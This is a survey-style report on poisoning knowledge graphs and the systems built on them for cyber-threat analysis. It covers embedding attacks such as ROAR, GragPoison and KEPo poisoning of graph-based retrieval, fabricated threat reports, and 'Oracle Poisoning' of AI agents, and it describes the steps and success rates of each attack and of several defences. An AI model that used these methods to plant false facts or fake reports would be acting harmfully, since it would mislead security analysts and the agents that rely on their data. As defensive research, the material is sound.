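2. Score every existing fact about the subject twice, once at its present point and once at the shifted point. Facts that fit well now but would fit badly after the shift are holding the point in place, so they are the best ones to delete.
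3. To attack by adding facts instead, look for false ones that fit the shifted point better than the present one.
4. Make the highest-ranked changes, up to the budget.

They tested this on 100 target facts from each of two standard graphs, WordNet (a database of word meanings) and Freebase (a collection of general knowledge). On the WordNet graph, deleting one chosen fact per target lowered TransE's HIT@10 from 0.70 to 0.26, while deleting a random fact left it at 0.71. Adding six chosen facts per target lowered it to 0.53, compared with 0.68 for six random ones. The Freebase graph has many more facts per entity and was less affected. Eight chosen additions lowered HIT@10 from 0.49 to 0.42, but eight random ones also lowered it to 0.46, so only slightly more than half of the small drop came from the attacker's choice of facts.

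The same study also tested an indirect attack that changes facts about the target's neighbours, so checking the target's own facts reveals nothing wrong. This needed far more changes than the direct attack. On the WordNet graph, 20 additions per target lowered TransE's HIT@10 only from 0.70 to 0.67, because most of the effect on a neighbour never reaches the target.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, estimated how much each training fact had contributed to a prediction. Calculating this exactly, by retraining the model without each fact in turn, would take far too long. They then deleted the most influential fact, or replaced one of its two entities to make a false fact. The damage to mean reciprocal rank was up to 62% greater than with earlier methods.

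In a second paper, *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021), Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues exploited regularities that the model has learned. Many relations are symmetric. For example, if one malware family shares code with another, the reverse is also true. An attacker who wants the model to predict that family A shares code with family B can therefore add the reverse fact, (B, shares code with, A). This moves the decoy answer, B, above the true answer in the ranking. The attack based on symmetry worked on every combination of model and graph they tried.

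These attacks all start from a chosen target. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the whole model worse without knowing which model it was or what queries it would receive. They first learned logical rules from the graph. In a threat graph, one such rule might be that malware that exploits a flaw in a product also targets that product. They then either deleted facts that supported the most reliable rules, or corrupted unreliable rules and added the false facts that followed from them. Most of the seven models they tested, though not TransE, withstood additions better than deletions.

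Some attacks are now designed for stealth. The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes one, MaSS, that requires no access to the model, keeps its false facts semantically sensible and preserves performance on clean facts.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, compared several approaches with a budget of one changed fact per target. In their own method, a language model picks the fact from a short list and explains its choice. They attacked only facts that all four of their embedding models had ranked first, so every figure below starts from 100%. The figures show how many targets still ranked first in DistMult, a model that multiplies embeddings instead of adding them:

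| How the attacker chose the fact | WordNet, one deleted | WordNet, one added | Freebase, one deleted | Freebase, one added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 84% | 96% | 54% | 54% |
| Direct attack of 2019 | 75% | 95% | 50% | 53% |
| Influence estimates | 20% | 77% | 48% | 55% |
| Logical rules | 20% | 74% | 50% | 52% |
| Language model | 14% | 84% | 48% | 51% |

On the Freebase graph, no method in the table did much better than random changes. The random changes seem to have done a lot of damage, but much of that drop probably came from retraining. The targets were facts that four models had all ranked first, and some would have lost first place in any new training run. Retraining on the unchanged graph would show how many.

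On the WordNet graph, deleting links was far more effective than adding them. One published example suggests why. To stop the model from linking "feverish" to "pyrexia", the language model selected for deletion the same link in the opposite direction, which had made the answer easy to infer. A threat graph that stores its links in both directions could have the same weakness. However, deletion requires write access to the database or some way to get true facts rejected, so an attacker who can only publish reports is limited to additions.

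Threat graphs may be closer to the WordNet case. By Xi and colleagues' counts, their cyber-threat graph has about 5.6 facts per entity, compared with 2.3 in their WordNet graph and 41 in their Freebase graph. These are averages, and a newly reported malware family, the kind analysts are most likely to ask about, might have only two or three facts.

### ROAR: an attack on threat-hunting queries

The attacks above target single links, but analysts ask questions that combine several. Xi and colleagues designed ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations) to attack such queries, and tested it on a graph built from real threat data. The graph has 178,000 entities, 996,000 facts and 23 types of relation, from three public sources:

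- CVE, the standard list of known software flaws, supplied the flaws and the products, versions and vendors they affect.
- ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, supplied tactics, techniques and attack patterns.
- The US National Vulnerability Database supplied remedies for the flaws.

Given some observations about an incident, the system named either the flaw that the attacker had probably exploited or a remedy for that flaw, depending on the query. The researchers removed the facts needed to answer the test queries, so the system had to infer the answers. It did this very well without an attack, with a HIT@5 of 1.00 for flaws and 0.99 for remedies.

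In the main test, the trigger was any query about a flaw in Google Chrome. The attacker wanted the system to answer "bypass a restriction" when asked for the flaw and "download new Chrome release" when asked for the remedy. The second answer is often good advice, so the experiment measures how well an attacker can control the answers, not how much harm they would do.

The attack has four steps, illustrated here with the BusyBox example. The attacker wants every query about malware that targets BusyBox to return "credential reset".

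The attacker builds a surrogate by training embeddings and query operations on a partial copy of the graph. The attacker knows which type of embedding the target system uses but not its training queries or exact network. In the experiment, the surrogate's networks had two layers and the target's had four.

**Find where the points should move.** The attacker first ignores facts and works only with embeddings. They adjust the points of BusyBox and its neighbours, and keep all the others fixed, to minimise

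(average distance from BusyBox queries to "credential reset") + λ × (average distance from other queries to their true answers).

The second term penalizes the attacker for damage to other queries. This step is much easier than choosing facts directly, because points can move by small amounts while a fact is either in the graph or not.

**Find facts that would move them there.** The attacker goes through the possible new facts about BusyBox and its neighbours. A fact is plausible only if the graph already contains the same relation between entities of those two categories. For example, (BrickerBot, launches, DDoS) is plausible because other malware launches attacks. The attacker then scores each plausible fact by how well it fits the adjusted points:

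fit(*v*, *r*, *v*′) = −distance(move *r* from *v*, *v*′)

The attack uses the facts with the best fit, 100 by default, as poison. They don't have to mention the false remedy, so a reviewer who checked only new "has remedy" links could miss them.

After an attacker releases false facts and they enter the target graph, they affect its answers the next time the system trains its embeddings. A tester who adds the facts but queries the old embeddings would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

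ROAR also includes query misguiding, in which malware shows extra behaviour to mislead the analyst. The attacker starts from the target answer and works backwards to find evidence that would pull the query towards it. For example, suppose the target answer is "credential reset", which is a remedy for Miori, a malware family linked to remote code execution. BrickerBot's author therefore adds remote code execution to BrickerBot. The analyst then asks about malware that targets BusyBox and launches both PDoS and remote code execution attacks, and the extra condition draws the result towards "credential reset". If no malware in the graph met all three conditions, an exact search would return nothing, which might alert the analyst. The embedding system returns its nearest guess instead.

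The attacker can add evidence this way but can't remove any. The combined attack alternates between the two methods, choosing false facts to suit the misleading evidence and then new evidence to suit those facts.

### How well the attack worked

These are the HIT@5 results for queries containing the trigger. In the first two rows, the attacker wanted one particular answer. In the last two, a separate version of the attack aimed for any wrong answer, so lower figures mean more damage.

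| What the figure measures | No attack | Better of two older attacks | False facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer, flaw queries | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Target answer, remedy queries | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Correct answer, flaw queries | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Correct answer, remedy queries | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

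The older attacks, adapted from the 2019 study and from the work on relation patterns, pulled the trigger's entities towards the target answer without accounting for the queries those entities would appear in. ROAR optimises for whole queries, which probably explains most of the difference.

Counting an attack as successful whenever the target answer reaches the top five is fairly generous. For flaw queries, the target answer's mean reciprocal rank was 0.39 with false facts alone, so it ranked first in at most 39% of queries. With both methods, it ranked first in at most 61%. An analyst who reads all five suggestions would often still see the right answer. When the attack aimed for any wrong answer and used false facts alone, the right answer stayed in the top five for 72% of flaw queries.

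Results for queries without the trigger hardly changed. On the threat graph, false facts lowered HIT@5 by 0.01 or 0.02 and mean reciprocal rank by at most 0.05. The older attacks lowered HIT@5 on these queries by up to 0.11, so a team that monitored general performance would have been more likely to notice those attacks.

Queries with more conditions were more resistant to the attack, because each condition limits the possible answers. Longer chains of relations made queries easier to corrupt, because the approximation errors add up at each step. The attack also worked on queries about flaws missing from the graph. When the researchers removed a quarter of the flaws and asked for their remedies, false facts still raised the target answer's HIT@5 from 0.01 to about 0.51. This test is much like an analyst asking about a newly discovered flaw.

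### What the attacker needs

In the tests with partial copies, the attack became much weaker when the surrogate had less than half of the threat graph's facts. If the system accepts queries from outsiders, an attacker could enlarge the surrogate by asking which entities link to a known one and repeating the question for each answer. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (2025) describes a way to recover the structure of a private graph through its query interface. The attacker still has to match each recovered node to a real item, but someone who knows the field could do some of this from published threat reports.

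The type of model made a bigger difference than Xi and colleagues suggest. They also tried a surrogate that used a different embedding type and different query operations from the target. They describe the attack as transferring between models, but much of its effect on the threat graph disappeared:

| Increase in the target answer's HIT@5, flaw queries | Same type of model | Different type |
|---|---|---|
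| False facts | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Misleading evidence | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.66 | 0.34 |

False facts lost more than 70% of their effect when the attacker's surrogate model was a different type from the target. Keeping the model type secret may give some protection, though an attacker could prepare facts against several types at once. A tester should run the attack with both a matching and a mismatched surrogate, because a matching surrogate alone may overstate the risk from an outsider.

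The combined attack came close to its best performance with only 50 to 100 false facts and one or two pieces of misleading evidence. But ROAR adds the facts directly to the graph, so an outsider who can only publish reports would have to allow for some facts being lost during extraction.

### Defences and their costs

Xi and colleagues tested two defences. The first deletes the facts that fit worst with the embeddings, on the assumption that planted facts will fit poorly, but the attacker uses the same measure of fit to choose which facts to plant. Deleting the worst 10% of facts lowered normal HIT@5 on flaw queries from 1.00 to 0.93, and deleting 30% lowered it to 0.72. Going from 10% to 30% lowered the false-fact attack's HIT@5 by 0.23, only slightly more than the 0.21 drop in normal HIT@5.

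This filter does so much damage because it deletes 30% of the graph, about 299,000 facts, to remove the 100 that the attacker planted. Even if it caught all 100, more than 99.9% of the deleted facts would be legitimate. The planted facts are also hard to detect, because the attacker chose them for their good fit and training on them will have improved that fit further. A team could probably reduce the damage by applying the filter only to new facts, using embeddings trained before those facts arrived.

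The second defence is adversarial training. For each training query, the defender creates a version with misleading evidence and trains the system to still give the correct answer. This weakened attacks that aimed for one particular answer, especially when the defender trained with more pieces of misleading evidence than the attacker used. It was much less effective against attacks that aimed for any wrong answer. It did not stop false facts, because an attacker can add them to the graph without changing the query.

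Later researchers have mostly studied other attacks and defences instead of repeating ROAR, so its results on threat data still rest largely on the original experiment. One newer approach trains embeddings to tolerate noise. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) measures the result with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an embedding many times and counts how often the model still gives the right verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the right verdict wins with probability *p*, no shift smaller than

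radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the smoothed verdict, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.1 × 1.28 ≈ 0.13.

This radius limits how far an embedding can safely move, but it doesn't give the number of false facts needed to move it that far. In the two-dimensional example, one false remedy shifts BrickerBot's prediction by 0.45, well beyond the radius of 0.13. If BrickerBot had 40 true remedies, two false ones would shift it by only 0.11. The same radius can therefore protect a well-documented item but not a new one.

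*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proposes a defence that aims to count facts directly. The defender makes 100 random copies of the graph, keeping each fact with a probability of 70% to 90%, and trains a model on each copy. For every query, each model votes for its ten highest-ranked answers. The answer with the most votes wins, so a false fact has to influence many models at once.

On TransE, this cut the success rate of the MaSS attack from 92.3% to 8.7% over 1,000 trials. An adaptive attack that changed 50 facts, concentrated on well-connected entities, succeeded 14.3% of the time. Results for two other embedding models were similar. Training the 100 models took 18 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and each query took 0.8 seconds on eight such processors. A team whose graph changes daily would have to repeat the training often. Guo doesn't give clean performance alongside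 these success rates, so it isn't clear how much the missing facts reduce accuracy.

The defence also comes with a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a given budget can change an answer. If each copy keeps a fact with probability *p*, and the winning answer gets a share *v* of the votes, the stated number of changed facts it can withstand is

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) / (2 × |ln(1 − *p*)|), rounded down.

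With *p* = 0.7 and 92% of the votes, the bound is 2.44/2.41 ≈ 1.01, so the guarantee covers one changed fact. With 71% of the votes, the average for the most stable of the three models, the bound is 0.37, so the guarantee covers none. Both are far below the 100 facts that ROAR adds.

Even the guarantee against one fact seems too strong. When *p* = 0.7, an added false fact appears in about 70 of the 100 copies. If it makes every copy containing it give the same false answer, that answer wins by about 70 votes to 30. Few facts may have that much influence, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover them. Keeping only 10% of the facts in each copy would be safer, because one false fact could then change only about ten votes, but models trained on so little of the graph would probably give poor answers. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence for this defence than the certificate.

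Evidence on threat data is limited. Guo reports 97.1% detection on a cyber-threat graph with 50 false facts, but only in a single sentence that doesn't describe the graph or give a false positive rate. It is also unclear what counted as a detection, because the defence as described picks answers by vote.

None of these defences protects a system that reads the graph without embeddings. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that an AI agent can query the stored facts directly, and in *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that answer from retrieved facts. A team that uses both kinds of system on one graph should run its tests on both, because a planted fact that barely changes an embedding can still appear word for word in an agent's answer.

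## Fabricated reports that are turned into graph facts

In the ROAR experiments, the attacker adds facts straight to the graph. An outsider who can't do that has to publish a report and rely on the team's own software to turn its claims into facts. The graph then stores the claims without the context that might have made a reader doubt them. An analyst who reads on an unknown blog that a password reset "may also help" against BrickerBot can see the hedge, the source and the date. The triple (BrickerBot, has remedy, credential reset) omits all three, so they are lost unless the team stores them separately.

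### One false sentence on its way into the graph

Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this attack on a threat graph in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*. They further trained GPT-2, a small public language model with 117 million parameters, for 23 hours on 1,000 articles from Krebs on Security, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Given the opening of a real text, the model wrote a continuation that mixed true and false claims. One continuation described a Chinese hacking group as Russian.

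The researchers traced one fake report through an extraction pipeline. The report opened with a real headline about the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to the company's Orion network software, and continued with a garbled claim about a user clicking an icon.

1. **Entity recognition.** A model trained on security text labelled "SolarWinds hack" as a campaign. It also labelled two fragments of the sentence, "clicks an icon" and "connect the service", as attack patterns.
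2. **Relation extraction.** A neural network took the embeddings of each pair of entities and predicted how they were related. It linked the campaign to both fragments with the relation "uses".
3. **Merging.** The graph already had a node for the SolarWinds hack, built from true reports, so the two false facts joined the true ones there.

A query for campaigns that used "clicks an icon" now returned the SolarWinds hack. A query for the attack patterns in the SolarWinds hack returned four results, two true and two false, with nothing to tell them apart.

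Because the merging step combined the fake report's facts with those about a famous incident, the fake changed the answers to questions about that incident. A fake about an unknown malware family would have created a node that analysts had no reason to look up. A check against the graph's schema would probably have accepted the false facts, since a campaign can use an attack pattern.

The demonstration gives no success rate because Ranade and colleagues traced only one sentence. The false facts were also closer to nonsense than to anything an attacker would choose. The researchers suggested that an attacker could replace the names in a fake with chosen ones, such as the address of a malicious server, but left this for later work.

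### Could professionals spot the fakes?

Ranade and colleagues also asked ten cybersecurity professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, to label texts as true or fake. The test used 56 true texts and 56 fakes, which GPT-2 wrote from the first sentences of the true ones. Each person rated 28 true and 28 fake texts, never saw a true text together with its fake version, and could not use a search engine.

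| | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| True texts | 206 | 74 |
| Fake texts | 220 | 60 |

The professionals accepted 220 of 280 fakes, or 78.6% (the paper rounds this down to 78.5%), and 206 of 280 true texts, or 73.6%. Overall, they judged 266 of 560 texts correctly, or 47.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing. The paper gives 36.8% for overall accuracy in one place, but its table doesn't support that figure.

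The professionals labelled 76% of all the texts as true, so the 78.6% shows that they couldn't tell fake texts from real ones, not that the fakes were unusually convincing. The ratings cover only 56 different fakes, and an analyst at work could look a claim up. Still, the test suggests that careful reading is not enough to catch a fake.

### What later language models change

The fakes that the professionals caught had more language errors than the ones they missed, and newer models make far fewer such errors. Their text is also hard to detect with software. One common method measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested this method on poisoned text written by two models. The AUC was 0.53 for GPT-4o's text, barely better than guessing. It was 0.68 for text by Llama 3.1-8B, a much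 smaller model, and catching 80% of that poisoned text meant also flagging 60% of the clean text.

Newer models also give the attacker more control. GPT-2 continued a sentence with likely text, whereas a newer model can write a report that is accurate except for one false fact the attacker chose. It can also write fake alerts that fool a relevance classifier.

Defenders now also use language models for extraction. Besides CTINEXUS, the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists LLM-TIKG and AttacKG+. Such a model is probably less likely to store "clicks an icon" as an attack technique, but it can still store a fluent false claim, because its task is to extract what a report claims.

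### Why a graph weakens attacks on document retrieval

Many language-model systems answer questions by plain retrieval. They find passages similar to the question and put them into the prompt. PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack on these systems, uses passages that repeat the target question and then state a false answer. The repeated question makes the system retrieve the passage, and the false answer misleads the model.

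Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on four sets of about 300 questions, with five passages of up to 30 tokens for each question. They built the cyber-security set from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Most questions required two linked facts, such as which technique a malware family uses and what mitigates that technique. In the table, any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, and the last column shows GragPoison, which Liang and colleagues designed for graphs.

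| Dataset | PoisonedRAG on plain retrieval | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |

Building a graph disrupts PoisonedRAG in several ways. The extractor reduces each passage to entities and relations, so repeating the target question in the poisoned text loses its effect. If a true statement and a false one appear in the same passage, the extracting model tends to keep the true one. When GraphRAG selects relations to retrieve, it favours entities with many links, and a newly planted remedy has hardly any. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) add in *KEPo* that such poison tends to form small clusters cut off from the rest of the graph, which rank low in retrieval.

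This protection is only partial. PoisonedRAG still produced wrong answers to more than two thirds of the cyber-security questions.

### Linking false claims to real events

GragPoison corrupts a fact in the middle of the reasoning instead of the final answer. For example, the questions "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?" both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses. If the graph stores the wrong technique, both answers will be wrong. The attack has three steps:

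1. **Choose the relations.** The attacker can't see the graph, so a language model infers which facts each target question depends on. The attacker then picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats until every question has one.
2. **Add a rival for each relation.** Three short texts claim that the malware has switched to a different technique. They date the change after the true fact, deny that the old fact still holds and give a reason for the change.
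3. **Add support.** Five further entities link to both the malware and the false technique.

The third step exploits the fact that GraphRAG ranks well-connected entities higher. Suppose the true technique has four links and the false one has only its link to the malware. Adding five supporting entities gives the false technique six links, so it ranks above the true one. In the experiments, adding three supporting relations to a graph with none raised the success rate by roughly 40 to 60 percentage points.

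Claiming a recent change also made the attack more effective. When the attacker knew which relations each question used, the full attack succeeded on 98% of the cyber-security questions. Removing the later date lowered the success rate by 33 points, and removing the reason for the change lowered it by 23.5 points.

The poisoned text averaged about 117 tokens per cyber-security question, compared with 138 for PoisonedRAG, because each false relation affected 2.3 questions on average. A version of the attack that aimed for one particular wrong answer succeeded 95% of the time. Rewording the questions made no difference on this dataset, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Labels that rated how far to trust each source helped more, at least on the general-knowledge questions.

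These results on threat data are strong, but Liang and colleagues produced the text by filling templates with ATT&CK entries, which makes relations easy to extract. An extractor would probably miss more of the poison in real vendor reports, just as it misses more of the true facts.

KEPo builds a short history around the claim of a recent change. The attacker asks the system the target question and notes the true answer. A language model then writes a series of events leading from that answer to the false claim, which it dates to the day of the attack. It also invents an earlier stage that leads up to the true answer, and adds sources and background. As a result, the extractor links the false claim to real entities, and the answering model tends to treat it as the latest development.

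Chen and colleagues explain the effect with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text *Y* is after a text *X*:

PPL(*Y* | *X*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*)^(−1/|*Y*|)

Here |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. Suppose a false claim of four tokens has a probability of 1 in 10,000 when it follows the true fact. Its perplexity is 10,000^(1/4) = 10. Now suppose a four-token story comes first, with a probability of 1 in 100, and makes the claim almost certain. The eight tokens together have a perplexity of 100^(1/8) ≈ 1.8.

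This argument assumes that the story is less surprising than the bare claim. An experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence. When they left the story out, KEPo's success rate against LightRAG's local search fell from 63.3% to 36.6% on a set of questions about fiction.

They compared the attacks on that set, a medical set and MuSiQue, but not on threat data. These are average success rates, counting only answers that supported the attacker's claim:

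| Target system | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

All three attacks worked equally well on plain retrieval, so KEPo's advantage comes from how it handles the graph. In GraphRAG, local search looks for entities and relations close to the question, while global search ranks summaries of clusters, in which one short fake report has little effect. The search mode therefore affects the result as much as the choice of attack, and a tester should use whichever mode the team's analysts use.

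KEPo needed only about 100 to 120 words per target, and longer texts barely helped. Linking several fakes together raised its success rate by only one or two points. Poison written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, worked almost as well in local search as poison written by GPT-4o. Some of KEPo's successes were on questions that the clean system already answered incorrectly. On questions that the clean system had answered correctly, KEPo's success rate against GraphRAG's local search was 63.1% instead of 72.2%.

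GragPoison succeeded less often in these tests than in its original paper. On MuSiQue, for example, it succeeded 80.2% of the time against GraphRAG's local search, compared with 89.2% in the original paper. Testers should therefore run an attack on their own system instead of relying on a published success rate.

### Small edits to trusted text

An attacker may not need to publish a new report. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, changed a few words in texts the target system already used, as someone might do by editing Wikipedia.

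Their targeted attack looks for the cluster of entities where a small change would do the most damage. It gives each cluster that contains the target entity a score:

*V* = (1 + *D*)(1 + *C*) / log(1 + *L*)

*D* reflects how many links the target has within the cluster, *C* reflects how often it lies on the shortest path between two other entities, and *L* is the length of the cluster's summary. The score is highest for a central entity in a cluster with a short summary. The attacker then has a language model rewrite the few passages that matter most for the question.

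The researchers tested this on *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia pages about economic crises, with 20 to 30 questions for each text. The attack succeeded 89.5% to 93.1% of the time. The average success rate was 55.8% when they rewrote only one passage and 91.2% when they rewrote three. The attack changed an average of 155 words in the novel and more than 300 in each Wikipedia page. The 48-word change that the paper highlights was the smallest for the novel.

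This attack is also less practical than it sounds, because the attacker needs the graph, or a good copy of it, to calculate the scores. Yet the paper assumes that the attacker has no access to the graph. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because it requires knowledge of the database.

A second attack by Wen and colleagues disrupts the merging step and doesn't require a copy of the graph. It changes pronouns and names so that the extractor misses that two mentions refer to the same thing. In a threat graph, this could split a malware family into two nodes, one linked to its targets and the other to its remedy, so a query that needs both would fail. Changing 60 words in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War lowered GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50%. A cruder attack, replacing words with synonyms, lowered it only to 85%. The poisoned graph had about as many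 links as the original, but only 28% of the original links survived.

Some of those links might have disappeared without an attack, because a language model rarely extracts exactly the same facts twice. Rebuilding the graph from the unedited text would show how many. The accuracy figures are also coarse, since they are based on 20 to 30 questions, each worth three to five percentage points. It is clearer that the detectors failed, since those that looked for unnatural or suspicious passages had an F1 of at most 0.13 against either attack.

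### Text and graph attacks at the same budget

These researchers used different datasets and definitions of success, so their figures can't show whether it is easier to poison a system through its text or its graph. He compared the two on one LightRAG system, with the same 150 questions, scoring rules and budget of five passages per question. The questions are about UK construction rules, so the success rates may not apply to threat intelligence, but the design would work just as well there.

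The text attack followed PoisonedRAG, using passages that repeated the question and stated a false value in the style of a regulation. The graph attack followed GragPoison, using passages that added a competing relation to an entity that also appeared elsewhere in the regulations and claimed that a different rule applied. The graph attack's passages didn't repeat the question or claim a recent change, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of attacking the graph.

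The text attack succeeded against 33 targets and the graph attack against 22. Both succeeded against 13 of these, so 20 fell only to the text attack and 9 only to the graph attack. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the text attack would happen by chance about 3% of the time. He had registered seven main tests, and correcting for that number put the first significance threshold at 0.7%. The result therefore doesn't support He's prediction that the graph attack would do better, but it doesn't establish that the text attack is stronger.

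Both rates are far below those that Liang and colleagues found, partly because He scored more strictly. Under the text attack, 60% to 62% of answers lacked the correct value, which is close to the 57% to 63% of questions that LightRAG answered wrongly under PoisonedRAG in Liang and colleagues' tests. Scoring doesn't explain the whole gap for the graph attack. Under that attack, 50% to 52% of answers lacked the correct value, while GragPoison caused wrong answers to 77% to 95% of questions on LightRAG when the attacker knew which relations the questions used. The graph attack in He's tests lacked the claim of a recent change, which was the most effective part of GragPoison's wording, and the answering model was newer.

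He tested that kind of claim separately, with three fabricated notices that a rule had changed in 2026. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current. Under the scoring rules, 10 of the 18 still counted as correct because they also mentioned the true value, though they described it as out of date. An answer that called the right malware remedy "superseded" would pass the same check, so testers need to score answers on which remedy they currently recommend.

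The tone of the answers gave little indication that they had become less accurate. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points but reduced the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3 points. In a separate run on an index containing poisoned text, the model gave three quarters of its answers the highest confidence rating. Only 62% of those were correct, compared with 91% on the clean index.

### How He's defences did

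He tested three defences against the graph attack on 72 questions, but not against the text attack, which had succeeded more often:

- The source filter gives a higher rank to passages from a list of approved documents and checks each document's hash.
- The graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of official values and removes links that contradict them.
- The answer check uses a small language model to judge whether the cited passages support each sentence, and withholds the answer if they don't.

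| Defence | Attack success | Refused | Correct, with refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 45% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% |

The source filter was the only defence that clearly helped. It kept every planted passage out of the prompt without evaluating the passage's claims, and He measured no loss of accuracy on the clean index. However, a version configured to compare passages with the results of a different graph search lost 32 points of clean accuracy.

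The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half the questions, and the attack mostly disputed which rule applied instead of contradicting a number. False passages also still reached the answering model directly. The answer check lowered the attack's success rate mainly through the refusals described earlier. In the main run, every refusal occurred because the check could not confirm a sentence, not because it found a contradiction.

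He also designed adaptive attacks for each defence. These did no better against all three defences combined, because the source filter removed their passages too. This result gives little evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who gets a false document onto the approved list.

The source filter also let through some false claims in LightRAG's descriptions of entities and relations. LightRAG compiles each description from several documents without recording which document each statement came from, and it puts the descriptions into the prompt along with the retrieved passages. When attacks succeeded despite the filter, the answers cited no planted passage. For two questions where this happened, He captured the full prompt three times each and found the false claim in the descriptions every time, but never in the passages.

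The same gap appeared when He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the index and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 when the amendment was on the approved list. When it was in the index but not on the list, the filter should have hidden it, yet the system answered 17 correctly. The amendment's wording had reached the prompt through the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where He could check. A threat report that a team has rejected could reach its analysts in the same way, so a source filter has to work before extraction as well as during retrieval.

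## AI agents that query a poisoned graph

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database or a search engine, and use the results to decide what to do next. It can query a graph database directly, without embeddings or text retrieval. If the database contains a false fact, the agent receives it as stored, whether the fact came from a fabricated report or from someone with write access.

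### How a false fact becomes a false conclusion

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Suppose an attacker has added the triple (BrickerBot, has remedy, credential reset) to the example graph, and an analyst asks whether resetting passwords will remedy a BrickerBot infection.

1. The agent turns the question into a database query. In Cypher, the query language of Neo4j, it might write `MATCH (m {name: "BrickerBot"})-[:HAS_REMEDY]->(r) RETURN r.name`.
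2. The tool runs the query and returns "credential reset".
3. The agent reads the reply and concludes that a password reset will work.

Every step works as intended, but the conclusion is false. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues call this attack Oracle Poisoning. If *G* is the graph, *T*(*G*) the tool's reply and *A* the agent's reasoning, the attacker looks for an altered graph *G*′ such that

*A*(*T*(*G*′)) ≠ *A*(*T*(*G*)),

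while the agent still reasons consistently from the reply it gets. Better reasoning may not help, because the mistake is in the evidence.

Prompt injection, by contrast, works only if the model follows a planted instruction, such as "mark this alert as harmless". A filter that detects instructions would not flag "credential reset", because it is a common remedy stored where remedies normally are.

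### The Oracle Poisoning experiments

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested the attack on a company's working graph of its source code, which had about 42 million nodes. The graph records which functions call each other, which software packages a project uses and where programs send their monitoring data. Agents connected through a shared database login that allowed writing as well as reading. The researchers designed six scenarios:

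| What the attacker planted | New nodes | What the agent concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A fake new version and a fake successor of a package | 3 | Developers should use the attacker's package |
| A malicious library behind a trustworthy-looking package | 3 | The library is a legitimate dependency |
| A function that supposedly makes user input safe | 3 | The program is protected against SQL injection |
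| A monitoring account at the attacker's address | 4 | The company is collecting its security events |
| Examples of insecure code | 6 | These are established patterns to copy |
| False security details on an existing function | 0 | Someone has fixed the flaw |

The main experiment used the third scenario, which involved SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a name. Before the poisoning, the agent found no record of the function that handles user requests and said it could not confirm any protection. The researchers then planted a chain of three functions in the graph, with a fake safety check in the middle, and the agent concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

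To compare models, they built a tool that returned this planted chain whatever the query. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each, whether the function was protected, and requested a yes or no with a brief reason. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Results were the same when the tool queried a real Neo4j database containing the planted facts. In the fake-package scenario, the models accepted the false data in all 270 trials.

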